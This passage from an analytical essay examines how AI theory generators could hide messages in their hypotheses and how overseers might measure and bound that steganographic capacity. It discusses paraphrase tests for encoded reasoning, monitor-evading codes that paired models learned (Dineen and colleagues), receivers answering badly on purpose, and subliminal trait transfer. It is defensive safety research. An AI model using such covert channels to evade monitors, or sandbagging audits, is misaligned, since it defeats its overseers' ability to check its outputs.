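There was no positive gap because any capable reader can tell, without a key, that a gloomy summary points to a rejection. A signal that helps both readers equally gives a gap of zero, however much information it carries.

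A signal can be harmful even when the gap is zero. In this experiment, nationality still influenced the decision, though the summary never mentioned it. When Anwar and colleagues asked both models to name the applicant's nationality, neither did better with the summary than without it. The models could detect the negative tone but not its cause. The overseer of a theory generator could face the same problem if the generator's hypotheses sounded more doubtful for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

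Public signals may also become private with more training. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in the earlier experiment first used tone, which anyone could read, and developed a code that gave it an advantage over an untrained reader only after much more training. They saw only the first stage themselves, and they attribute this to differences in the models' abilities and in training stability. An overseer who measures a gap of zero early in training should therefore measure it again later.

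### The dispute over paraphrasing and retraining

Anthropic has used paraphrasing to look for hidden reasoning. Roger, who ran the 2023 paraphrasing experiments with Greenblatt, introduced this test in 2025 in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*. He collected 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another model paraphrase them. He then took two copies of the base model, which had not yet learned to reason this way, and trained one on the originals and the other on the paraphrases.

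The copy trained on paraphrases solved almost as many problems as the other copy. It should have done worse if the wording had carried hidden steps that the model needed. Roger concluded that hidden reasoning in the wording played no significant role in the model's mathematical performance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes repeating the test with 11,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning. The two copies again performed very similarly, this time on problems from a mathematics competition. Anthropic concluded that information lost in paraphrasing hadn't contributed meaningfully to performance, and therefore that most of the information the model used in its mathematical reasoning was probably understandable to people.

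The first of these conclusions follows from the result, but the second also requires assuming that whatever survives paraphrasing means only what it appears to mean. Anwar and colleagues object to this assumption because a code carried by the meaning of the text would also survive paraphrasing and give the same result.

They argue that a difference between the copies would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have removed a code or damaged useful reasoning. Even if the original model used a code, the base model might not learn it from a limited number of examples. Both copies would then perform equally, for a reason unrelated to what the paraphraser removed.

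Roger had anticipated that a paraphraser might change the wording too little, or in a way that a reader could undo. To reduce the risk, he told it to follow standard style rules and let it choose partly at random. A commenter on his post pointed out that a paraphraser that turned every numbered list into a bulleted one would still preserve a code based on lists, much as reversing the order of clauses in the lake hypothesis would preserve the message hidden in it.

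A reply in that discussion calculates that if paraphrasing broke only a fifth of the links between the wording and any hidden content, hidden reasoning could account for up to five times the small loss that Roger observed, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Removing the visible reasoning altogether lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. The reply acknowledges that the estimate is rough, because the first few lines of reasoning may contribute more than the rest. But it gives good reason to think that the model did not depend heavily on coded wording, even if the paraphraser missed most of the code.

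The calculation doesn't work for codes in the meaning, because if a paraphraser breaks none of the links, multiplying the observed loss can't show how much hidden reasoning there is. The same discussion acknowledges that paraphrasing would not remove "semantic encoded reasoning". Its suggestion that current models do as little of this as of the other kind is only a guess.

The survival of the coded headings in the loan summaries doesn't show that they would have survived the paraphraser in Anthropic's 2026 test. Anwar and colleagues based their mild instructions on the ones Roger had used in 2025. Anthropic had since revised those instructions so that the paraphraser copied fewer long passages, and used a newer model. The result for semantic channels still applies, because a better paraphraser preserves meaning more faithfully.

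A model also has fewer choices of meaning in mathematics than in loan summaries, so the test is better suited to its original purpose than to checking theory generators. In the lake example, 29 of the 36 bits were in choices that a faithful paraphraser must keep, so a generator could use all 29 and still pass the test.

Another option is to paraphrase the reasoning while the model is still writing it, so that the model has to continue from the paraphrase. Roger tried this informally and found that it distracted the model. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks reduced its accuracy by 7% even without paraphrasing, so a drop in performance with paraphrasing would be hard to interpret.

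The contents pages of Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 list no paraphrase-and-retrain test. In the card, Anthropic reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Choosing the audit question

Measuring the steganographic gap doesn't require a perfect paraphraser, but the overseer has to ask the right question. Anwar and colleagues demonstrated this by scrambling the words in some mathematical reasoning while leaving the numbers unchanged. The gap was close to zero when they asked for the answer to the problem, because the sentinel could work from the numbers. With the same scrambling, the gap was large when they asked whether the text mentioned that the model knew it was being evaluated.

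Hidden information that is irrelevant to the question produces no gap. For example, a suitable detector can read a watermark that identifies the company behind a model, but the watermark doesn't help anyone solve a mathematics problem.

This is a problem with theory generators because much of the content they can choose freely doesn't affect predictions. If the overseer asks whether a new lake will turn green, knowing where the rain clouds came from won't help either reader answer. A generator could use that detail to reveal the result of a confidential survey, and the gap for this question would still be zero. To detect the leak, the overseer would have to ask about the survey.

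Anwar and colleagues suggest using a set of questions based on specific threats. When the estimator is the suspected receiver, an obvious choice is the question it will have to answer in use. The overseer can ask that question and see whether the hypotheses improve the estimator's answers more than the sentinel's. This test wouldn't reveal a message meant for a human reader or for a later version of the generator. It could also miss a message that made the estimator's answers worse, since the gap measures only how much a text helps.

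A receiver that recognises the test could also answer badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do convincingly, though they don't claim to have solved the problem. Ignoring the text completely would look suspicious, so the receiver would have to match the sentinel's performance, and overseers can keep the sentinel's identity secret.

### Estimating meaning entropy from samples

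An overseer who can't guess the secret can still try to measure how much information the generator could hide. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) introduced a way to detect answers that a language model has made up. The method is to ask the model the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Made-up answers tend to differ in meaning from one attempt to the next.

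The same calculation gives an estimate of meaning entropy. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other. If n answers fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the estimate is

Ĥ = Σ (nᵢ / n) · log₂(n / nᵢ)

If a generator explains the wet grass ten times and names rain seven times, the sprinkler twice and dew once, the estimate is 1.16 bits.

Grouping mistakes can raise or lower the estimate. If the grouping program put the sprinkler and dew together because neither is rain, the estimate would drop to 0.88 bits. If it split the seven rain answers into groups of four and three because some said "heavy rain" and others just "rain", the estimate would rise to 1.85 bits. That split would be a mistake only if the paraphraser treats "heavy rain" and "rain" as the same.

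For an overseer, merging different meanings is the more dangerous mistake, because it makes the channel look smaller than it is. It is also easy to make with long hypotheses. For example, the judge model that Jansen and colleagues used counted laws with different additional claims as duplicates.

When meanings differ by degree, as with "almost certainly" and "may", the order in which the program compares answers can change how it groups them.

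A small sample also makes the entropy estimate too low. With n answers, the estimate can't exceed log₂ n, so a hundred hypotheses can't give more than 6.6 bits. In the lake example, an honest generator's choice of lakes has an entropy of 7.1 bits. In a typical sample of a hundred hypotheses, about 50 would cite one of the four standard sets, and the other 50 would cite sets that were nearly all different. The estimate would be about 4.8 bits, a third too low.

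Estimating the entropy of the whole hypothesis is much harder. The generator in that example had about 11 bits of entropy if its digits were reproducible and 24 if they weren't. Even in the best case, the overseer would need about 2,100 samples to get an estimate as high as 11 bits and about 21 million to get one as high as 24. Estimating the entropy of each choice separately and adding the results is more practical, since the sum of the true entropies can't be lower than their joint entropy. A hundred samples are enough for a rough estimate of how often the generator mentions cold water, but far too few for the lakes.

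Taking more samples won't help an overseer detect the channel if the secret stays the same in every run. Suppose a generator has access to a confidential survey record and always cites one set of lakes if the survey found toxic algae and another if it didn't. An overseer who runs it a thousand times with the same record will see the same lakes every time and estimate the entropy of that choice as zero. A receiver who knows the code but hasn't seen the record still learns the survey's result.

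The overseer has measured H(K | data, M), the variation that remains when the secret M is fixed. But the limit on the channel is H(K | data), which also includes the variation that the secret causes. To measure H(K | data), he would have to change the record between runs, so he would need to suspect that the record mattered.

When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the *Nature* paper, Farquhar, who also led the earlier loan experiment, warned that "if an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He was talking about false answers, but the method would also miss a code that a generator follows consistently.

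## How could the capacity be reduced and bounded?

An overseer who can't reliably measure a hidden channel can still restrict the generator's choices. For example, if a rule sets the order of the clauses, that order can't carry a message. The overseer doesn't need to guess the code, the secret or the receiver, and the remaining choices set an upper limit on how much hidden information can get through. But most such restrictions also remove something useful, and the freedom they take away tends to reappear in a related choice.

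Before any reduction, the lake hypothesis can carry 36.3 bits of hidden information: 6.0 in its six optional assumptions, 10.2 in the choice of three lakes, 13.3 in the surplus digits, and 6.9 in the order of its five clauses.

### Delete assumptions that predict nothing

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, restates the old principle that scientists should add nothing to a theory unless it helps the theory account for data. He counts, in bits, the information in the theory as a debit and the information in the data it accounts for as a credit, and holds that only a theory with a positive balance deserves belief. An idle assumption, which accounts for no data, adds only to the debit. The prior in the Scientist AI design also penalises extra length, but a penalty only makes idle assumptions rarer, whereas an overseer can delete them.

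To find them, the overseer needs a list of questions, such as whether a given lake will turn green after heavy rain in January. A model answers the questions using the full hypothesis, then again with one assumption left out. If no answer changes, the assumption is removed. In the lake example, this removes the farmers' reasons for using fertiliser and the origin of the rain clouds, which reduces the capacity by 2 bits, to 34.3.

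The test requires a hypothesis that can be split into separate components. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system that already stores research ideas this way. Each component has a role, a source, a list of risks and a proposed test. If nobody can propose a test for a component, it would be an obvious candidate for deletion.

Removing assumptions one at a time can go wrong when two of them support the same prediction. Suppose the hypothesis states that the algae lacked phosphorus, not nitrogen, and also that the water contained plenty of nitrogen. Either statement implies that extra nitrogen alone will cause no bloom. Each seems unnecessary while the other is present, but deleting both would lose the prediction. The overseer therefore has to delete one and test the other again, in an order that the generator doesn't control. Even then,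 a generator that submits only one of the two statements can encode 1 bit by choosing which one to submit.

A model other than the estimator should answer the questions in this comparison. If the estimator has learned to read a code in the remark about the clouds, its answers will change when the remark is removed. The test will then count the remark as predictive and keep it because of the message it carries.

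The main drawback of deleting idle content is that explanations are lost. Someone who wants to prevent blooms may need to know why farmers use so much fertiliser, even though knowing this doesn't help predict anything about the lakes. Idle content can also become useful later, when somebody collects a new kind of data. Overseers could store the deleted assumptions, but the message would still get through if the estimator or later runs of the generator had access to them.

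A generator can also make an idle assumption look useful by attaching a prediction that nobody will check. If it writes that the clouds formed over the sea and brought salty rain, the remark now predicts something, so it passes the test unless the overseer has decided beforehand that the chemistry of rain is irrelevant. The overseer therefore has to write the list of questions. Even then, the four assumptions that do predict something about the lakes still carry 4 bits.

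### State numbers only as finely as the data allow

Surplus digits are the largest item in the lake example, and statisticians can identify them using the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, describes its basic idea as learning by compressing data. The best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data, which consists of the hypothesis with its parameters and whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. Adding digits to a parameter lengthens the first part but, up to a point, improves the fit and so shortens the second.

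*The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry* explains where that point lies. An estimate from limited data has a standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. It makes no sense to state the estimate more finely than that. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of data points n grows. If the plausible values span a range of length 1, steps of 1/√n divide it into √n distinguishable values, and picking one of them takes

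log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits.

Suppose each of the 20 lakes has 20 yearly records, or 400 in total. The rule then allows 20 distinguishable values, or 4.3 bits, per parameter. If any rainfall threshold between 32 mm and 52 mm was plausible before anyone looked at the records, the 20 values are 1 mm apart, so the records justify a threshold of 42 mm but not the extra precision of 42.17 mm. Four times as many records would halve the spacing and justify one more bit.

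Rounding to steps of one standard error discards very little. If the errors are normally distributed, it lengthens the unexplained part of the description by about 0.06 bits on average, while each extra decimal digit would add 3.3 bits to the hypothesis.

Rissanen also proved a limit on how short the average description can be, and *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* sets out the theorem. For a model with k parameters, the average description is longer than the entropy of the data by about (k/2) log₂ n bits, and no code does better except in special cases.

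The word "about" covers a term that doesn't grow with n but does depend on the model. *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) gives the fuller formula, which for one parameter θ is

½ log₂(n / 2π) + log₂ ∫ √J(θ) dθ

Here J(θ), the Fisher information, measures how sharply one data point distinguishes θ from nearby values. The result is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable versions of the model. If the parameter is the chance that a lake blooms in a given year, the integral equals π, and 400 records give 4.6 bits, or about 25 values, compared with 20 under the simple rule. With 10 records, the exact figure is 2.2 bits and the simple rule gives 1.7. For many kinds of model the integral is infinite, so an overseer would first have to limit the range of the parameter.

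The 4.3 bits are the length of an honest statement, not the capacity, because the data rather than the generator determine which of the 20 values is right. But the data only weakly distinguish neighbouring values, since a value one standard error from the best estimate still has 61% of its likelihood. A generator that can choose between 41, 42 and 43 mm can hide up to 1.6 bits in that choice, or up to 3.2 bits in total if the phosphorus threshold is equally loose.

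Overseers can remove all 13.3 bits by running the fit themselves with a fixed procedure, which leaves 21.1 bits. They can keep the unrounded result for later calculations, because digits that anyone can reproduce carry no message. Rounding is only needed when the generator does the fitting.

The generator can still influence what goes into the fit. If it may exclude a few doubtful records, it can push the estimate across a rounding boundary. It could also propose separate thresholds for spring and summer, and the split itself would convey information to the reader. These choices need rules too, though each can carry far less information than four freely chosen digits.

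### Let an independent process draw the cases

If a trusted program picks three of the 20 lakes at random, the generator cannot hide information in the choice of lakes. This removes 10.2 bits of capacity and leaves 10.9. Citing all 20 lakes would have the same effect without a random draw, but it would make the hypothesis longer.

The protection weakens if the generator decides which lakes go into the draw. With a pool of m lakes, the names that come out can still carry up to

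log₂ [C(20, 3) / C(m, 3)] bits.

The capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of trios the reader might have seen divided by the number that the chosen pool allows. A pool of ten lakes gives log₂(1,140 / 120), or 3.2 bits. A pool of three restores the full 10.2 bits, because the lottery can draw only one trio. But a generator that may exclude only one lake, perhaps because of a faulty rain gauge, can send at most 0.2 bits.

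A generator that can see the draw, withdraw its hypothesis and try again can wait for lakes that suit it. If it can choose among eight draws, it can pass 3 bits. The rest of the hypothesis therefore has to be final before the draw, and overseers have to count abandoned attempts.

Randomly chosen examples are often worse than deliberately chosen ones. A random draw might pick three small lakes from the same valley, which wouldn't show that a claim holds widely, or it might miss the one lake where somebody watched the whole sequence from rain to bloom. Overseers can get better examples by drawing one lake from each of three climates, provided that they define the climates themselves. When a single case provides most of the evidence, such as one patient with liver damage from a drug, examples shouldn't be chosen at random, and the hypothesis should cite every relevant case.

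### Fix the order of the clauses

A paraphraser can remove the information in the order of the clauses by shuffling them at random, but people then have to trust that the shuffle was random. If the order follows a fixed rule instead, anyone can check it afterwards. For the lake hypothesis, overseers could supply a template with headings for the trigger, the mechanism, the source of the phosphorus, the exceptions and the way a bloom ends. The five clauses fit these headings in only one order, so the template removes the remaining 6.9 bits of ordering and leaves 4.0 bits.

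A template works for one kind of hypothesis, while alphabetical order works for any. But alphabetical order depends on the first word of each clause, which the generator can change by writing "Blooms follow heavy rain" or "Heavy rain precedes blooms", so the sorting has to come after the paraphrasing. With a template, the generator can similarly choose where to put a clause that fits under two headings. It can also merge or split clauses. Five points in a fixed order can be divided into sentences in 16 ways, which can carry up to 4 bits unless the paraphraser decides where the sentences end.

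Listing causes in a fixed order is the least disruptive of these measures, but it erases the ranking when a scientist would have listed them from most to least important. The hypothesis would then have to state in words which cause matters most.

Overseers may also discover a carrier that none of these rules covers. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that telling a paraphraser which reasoning habit to neutralize removed much, but not all, of a signal that ordinary paraphrasing had left. This approach requires someone to identify the habit first, whereas a rule about clause order works against codes that nobody has noticed.

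### Keep what a second generator confirms

The four remaining assumptions make real predictions, so overseers can't simply delete them. But they can ask a second generator to derive a hypothesis from the same records, and then keep only the assumptions that appear in both hypotheses.

If the second generator is honest and states a particular assumption half the time, the untrusted generator can pass at most 0.32 bits through that assumption instead of 1, because the assumption often fails to appear even when the code calls for it. If the honest generator states it only one time in ten, the figure drops to 0.05 bits. But two honest generators that each state it at that rate would both state it only once in a hundred hypotheses, so the measure would remove nearly all such content. If the honest generator states the assumption nine times in ten, up to 0.76 bits can still pass, because the untrusted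 generator can keep the assumption out by omitting it, and a reader will notice when a nearly universal assumption is missing.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a method with a firmer guarantee. It uses several models and assumes that at least s of them are trustworthy, without needing to know which. The procedure draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability each model gives to that answer. It then accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them. An answer that only one model would be likely to produce has a low ratio and is usually rejected. After R rejections, the procedure returns nothing.

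Kalai and colleagues proved that one answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, where R is the maximum number of attempts. They showed that the procedure is equivalent to drawing R answers from the trustworthy models alone and letting the other models influence only which of these is returned, if any. This leaves R + 1 options. With up to three attempts, the limit is 2 bits, however many versions of the hypothesis there are.

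The limit does little to stop very short messages. Suppose an honest generator names rain or the sprinkler as the cause with equal probability, while a coded one always names rain for "yes" and the sprinkler for "no". With three attempts, the method returns a cause seven times in eight, and that cause always matches the code. The receiver learns 0.875 bits of a possible 1. Kalai and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with random strings. An ordinary string matches a one-bit secret half the time by chance, so the method often accepts a string that carries one. Longer secrets are less likely to be matched by chance, so the method is more likely to reject strings that carry them.

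They also tested consensus sampling on images. One of three sources hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each picture it made, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials. With one attempt, it returned no picture in 37% of trials, but with four attempts it always returned one. The coded source was an easy target because it gave its own picture a probability of 1 and every other picture zero. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works, and the theorem covers subtler senders.

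The method needs models that often agree. If two trustworthy models out of three overlap by 20%, the chance of getting no answer is at most 0.9 to the power R, where R is the number of attempts. Three attempts could therefore fail up to 73% of the time. Twenty attempts would cut this to 12%, but would raise the limit on the leak to 4.4 bits. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between language models may be tiny for long texts and much larger for short, tightly specified answers. This is a good reason to apply the other measures first, since two generators may well fill in a form with four tick-boxes the same way but will almost never write the same free-form hypothesis about lakes.

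Overseers would also have to run the models and do the sampling themselves, because the proof takes each model's probabilities as given. A generator that picked its hypothesis with a secret key and reported ordinary-looking probabilities would defeat the comparison.

Requiring agreement between generators fails if they share a code. Two copies of one model, or two models that learned from the same tampered data, may make the same choices for the same hidden reason, and the message then passes the agreement check. A shared habit can also leak information. If both generators mention cold water whenever the evidence is thin, the mention passes the check and reveals that the evidence is thin. Developing the generators separately makes this less likely, but it is hard to prove that they have nothing in common.

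Kalai and colleagues accept that their method may discard the best answer, because a "lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". This loss is tolerable for a chatbot, but a theory generator is partly meant to propose explanations that nobody else has thought of, and the method discards those first. The method's guarantee also applies to one answer at a time, so leaks add up when the generator writes many hypotheses.

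### When several hypotheses fit equally well

The counts for the lake example cover only the phosphorus explanation. Heavy rain also washes nitrogen off fields, makes sewers overflow and stirs up sediment from the lake bed. If all four explanations fit the records about equally well, a generator that proposes one of them can hide up to 2 bits in the choice. The rules about digits, examples and order do not affect this choice.

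Machine-learning researchers call this situation the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, describe an experiment in which the statistician Leo Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. If all 32 were equally acceptable, the choice among them could carry 5 bits.

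The overseer partly determines how many hypotheses count as equally good. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) counts models as competing if their error is within a set tolerance of a reference model's error, and notes that the right tolerance depends on the application. A stricter tolerance leaves the generator fewer options but may exclude the true explanation.

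Hsu and Calmon treat the choice of model as the input to a channel and its prediction as the output, then calculate the channel's capacity. They are concerned that an arbitrary choice of model may decide whether somebody gets a loan. If one lake hypothesis gives a 90% chance of a bloom and another gives 10%, then by their method the prediction can carry up to 0.53 bits about which hypothesis produced it. A yes-or-no prediction can never carry more than 1 bit, even with 32 models to choose from. Someone who reads the hypothesis learns more than someone who sees only a prediction, because the text shows which explanation the generator chose.

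Bengio and colleagues warn that if several answers to a question are equally correct, the AI has "degrees of freedom" that a hidden process could use to influence the world. They propose a training objective with a single correct probability for every question. This works for the estimator, which outputs a probability. But a single correct distribution over theories does not determine which theory the generator produces on a given run.

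A lottery could decide which explanation the system reports. Suppose the four explanations have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A trusted device produces a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.4, the system reports the phosphorus explanation. If it is from 0.4 to 0.7, the system reports the nitrogen one, and so on. The choice still has 1.85 bits of entropy, but it does not depend on the generator's secret, so it carries no message.

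Giving all four explanations equal chances would block the message just as well, but the reader would then see the weakest explanation as often as the strongest. Weighting them by probability avoids this. Another solution is to report all four in order, with their probabilities. This needs no random number and tells the reader more, but there is more to read when there are 32 explanations instead of four.

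### What overseers would have to verify

A lottery can only randomize the choice among the explanations that the generator submits. A generator that submits one explanation and conceals three others has made the choice itself, and can still encode 2 bits in it. Such concealment is hard to detect because a generator may also fail to find an explanation. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to a visually impaired person looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and concede that some theories may never be found. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories to evaluate, which would at least prevent it from leaving out a known explanation.

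Several generators could also contribute to the list, with none allowed to remove anything. An untrusted generator could then signal only by adding explanations. If it can produce a fifth explanation that the others did not, and that explanation is as probable as each of the other four, the lottery picks it at most one time in five. The choice between adding it and withholding it can therefore convey no more than 0.11 bits.

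The probabilities have to come from somewhere other than the generator. If the generator could give its preferred explanation a probability of 99%, the lottery would barely constrain its choice. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a system that partly deals with this. It keeps a register of hypotheses that an AI agent can add to but not erase from. A hypothesis's probability changes only when the agent attaches evidence that passes a check. The agent may call a hypothesis supported only if its probability is 80% or above, and refuted only if it is 20% or below.

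The agent still chose the starting probabilities. In experiments on crystal structures, every hypothesis that started above 70% ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have reserved high values for hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. For a lottery, an independent estimator should set the starting values too. It should receive each candidate in a standard form, so it can't respond to phrasing habits it shares with the generator.

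The probabilities don't have to be perfect. Suppose the phosphorus explanation gets 45% and the nitrogen one 25% when the secret is "yes", while both get 35% when it is "no". These errors leak only about 0.01 bits per hypothesis, so someone would have to read around a hundred hypotheses on the same question to learn one bit.

The random number should be unpredictable and drawn only after the list and the probabilities are final. Otherwise, the generator could arrange the list to suit the number. Official approval of a random-number source does not guarantee that its output is unpredictable. Kalai and colleagues cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency approved and that later turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

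Finally, somebody has to check that the system followed the procedure. Rinberg and colleagues' defence re-runs a model with its recorded random seed. They assume that the verifier is honest, that nobody can alter the logs unnoticed, that an attacker can't predict which outputs will be checked, and that no information escapes by other routes, such as the timing of responses. Re-running can expose tampering with the sampling, but not a code that training has built into the generator, because the re-run would reproduce the coded choice exactly. So the random draw has to replace the generator's choice among explanations, not just supply the seed for it.

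### The lake example after each measure

The table applies the measures in turn. Each figure is the most that a sender could pass if it ignored honest habits.

| Measure | Bits left | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | |
| Delete two idle assumptions | 34.3 | Overseers write the test questions |
| Fit both thresholds by a fixed procedure | 21.1 | Overseers choose the records and run the fit |
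| Draw the three lakes by lot | 10.9 | All 20 lakes are in the pool |
| Fix the order of the clauses | 4.0 | The rule allows only one order |
| Use consensus sampling with up to three attempts | 2.0 | Enough of the generators are trustworthy |
| Replace the generator's choice with a lottery | 0 | The list, the probabilities and the draw are all sound |

The three measures for digits, lakes and order remove 30.3 of the 36.3 bits, and they remove little that a scientist would miss. The last 4 bits are harder to remove because they are in the assumptions that lead to real predictions. If the sender had to state each of these assumptions only as often as an honest writer does, one time in ten, it could send only 1.9 of those 4 bits.

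If there are also four equally good main explanations to choose from, every figure down to the one for fixed clause order rises by 2 bits. The limit from consensus sampling stays at 2 bits because it depends on the number of attempts, not the number of hypotheses. A sound lottery over all the combinations still leaves no capacity.

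## When does a small remaining channel matter?

A channel's capacity limits the length of a hidden message, but not the harm it can do. The measures for the lake hypothesis might leave 2 or 4 bits. Whether that is too many depends on what information the generator has and what someone who can read the code would do with the message.

### The case for tolerating a few bits

Detailed instructions take far more than a few bits. English text compresses to roughly 1 bit per character, so a 500-word plan needs about 3,000 bits. At 3 bits per hypothesis, the generator would have to spread the plan over 1,000 hypotheses, and the receiver would have to collect them all in the right order. Stealing a large model this way is impractical, since the weights of a model with 30 billion 16-bit parameters would take 160 billion hypotheses.

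If a generator has never seen the confidential survey of toxic algae and can't infer the result from other data, its choice of lakes can't reveal that result. Overseers who can't close a channel can still withhold secrets from the generator, though a generator that reads less will miss some explanations. A message is also useless without a receiver that has the code, because anyone else who sees the three lakes learns only that the generator cited them.

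Bengio and colleagues also rely on serious harm being difficult to do in small steps, and their safety argument covers only harms that need many coordinated mistakes by the estimator. In one example, the estimator checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 healthy users would take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of possible estimators make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

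A shared code could make the errors far from independent. If the estimator learned to underestimate danger whenever the generator's statements contained a certain cue, that one pattern could produce all 10,000 errors. The system's safety would then depend on how rare such a pattern is, which is much harder to estimate.

### The case against

One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and some of those answers are valuable. For example, an investor would pay a lot to know whether a drug trial had failed.

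The receiver may also have the details already. In April 1775, lanterns in a Boston church steeple signaled to American patriots across the river whether British troops were leaving by land or by water. The signal carried only 1 bit, but the watchers had already decided what to do in either case. Similarly, a receiver that already has a 3,000-bit plan needs only a 1-bit signal to start carrying it out.

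Small amounts also add up over many hypotheses. At 3 bits each, 10,000 hypotheses carry 30,000 bits, or 3,750 bytes, which is enough for about 600 words of plain text, or 5,000 words with very good compression. A 256-bit encryption key would take 86 hypotheses. Theorizer wrote thousands of theories for a single study, so 10,000 is a realistic number for a machine.

Even an unreliable signal can get through if it is repeated. Suppose each hypothesis points to the right answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time. One hypothesis then carries only 0.03 bits, but a majority vote over 101 independent ones is right 98% of the time.

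A recipient can combine bits from several hypotheses only if it still has the earlier ones. The estimator keeps no memory between questions, so it can't combine bits across them unless other software supplies the history. But it may read several sets of statements from the generator while answering one question, and twenty statements at 3 bits each could carry 60 bits. People can remember hypotheses from earlier questions and archives can store them, so both allow bits to add up across questions.

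Bengio and colleagues face the same problem with risk, since many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large effect. They mention dividing a total risk budget among the releases as one remedy. Overseers could budget leaked bits the same way. If the secret is a 256-bit key, replacing it after every 40 hypotheses would leave at least 136 bits of each key unknown.

### Where a shared code could come from

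A generator and its receiver may never have had the chance to agree on a code in advance, as human conspirators can, but they could acquire one in other ways.

A small remaining channel matters most directly in joint training, because the estimator in the 2026 design learns partly from the generator's statements. When a source makes a claim, Bengio and colleagues require the statements the estimator considers to include the truth of that claim, but the generator can choose the others. If its choices happen to correlate with facts that help prediction, the estimator may learn to use those choices as information.

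Copies of one model have the same habits from the start, and a model can also pass habits to its successors through training data. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025, in experiments that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises. They prompted a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes picked up the trait, though the numbers contained no reference to cats. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

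Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found the same effect in ordinary prose. A teacher model, prompted to love a particular animal, paraphrased texts without changing their meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the student acquired the preference even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal. This is evidence that a paraphraser can pass on its own traits through its wording. It isn't evidence that a trait can survive paraphrasing by a trusted model, because the model with the preference did the paraphrasing. An overseer who used a copy of the generator to paraphrase its hypotheses might put the generator's habits back into the wording.

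A test for one trait may miss the transfer of related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show both the teacher's trait and related ones.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If so, models that undergo full training may be at less risk. But Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and the LoRA paper concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

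Two models could also share a code from the start because both tend to make the same choices. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option a "focal point" if it stands out so clearly that people choose it without consulting each other. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to more than 20 models and compares their choices with people's.

In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) separately asked copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to match four values with four sentences about the weather. Copies acting as sender and receiver favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. When a sender followed that order, a receiver with no previous contact identified every value. The receiver got every value wrong when the sentences were deliberately assigned in a way that broke the order, but feedback corrected this within eight rounds.

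Shared expectations helped much less with other messages. With compass directions, the two roles agreed completely when asked separately, but receivers still began the game well short of perfect accuracy. Unlike the weather, most choices in the lake hypothesis have no natural order, so a code for them would probably have to come from training or experience.

### How readily models learn hidden signals

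Experience can be enough for two models to learn to use a hidden channel. In the main experiment by Dineen and colleagues, one model knew which of four network connections was malicious and was told to keep this confidential. It summarized a public report unrelated to the secret, and a monitor checked the summary for leaks. A second model read the summary and chose a connection to block. Both models then learned whether the choice was right, and they scored as a team when it was.

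Nobody gave the models a code, but after 60 rounds, pairs of Sol models were right 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the monitor approved every final message. That accuracy requires at least 1.9 bits of information per message, out of a possible 2.

Without its record of earlier rounds, the receiver was right only 26% of the time on the same messages. An estimator with no memory between questions therefore couldn't learn a code this way while in use, though it could still learn one during training, when its weights change. In a simpler version of the game, Dineen and colleagues found that messages from the fourth round could be decoded better with the code the models eventually settled on than the receiver had decoded them at the time. Archived hypotheses that no model can decode today may therefore be readable later.

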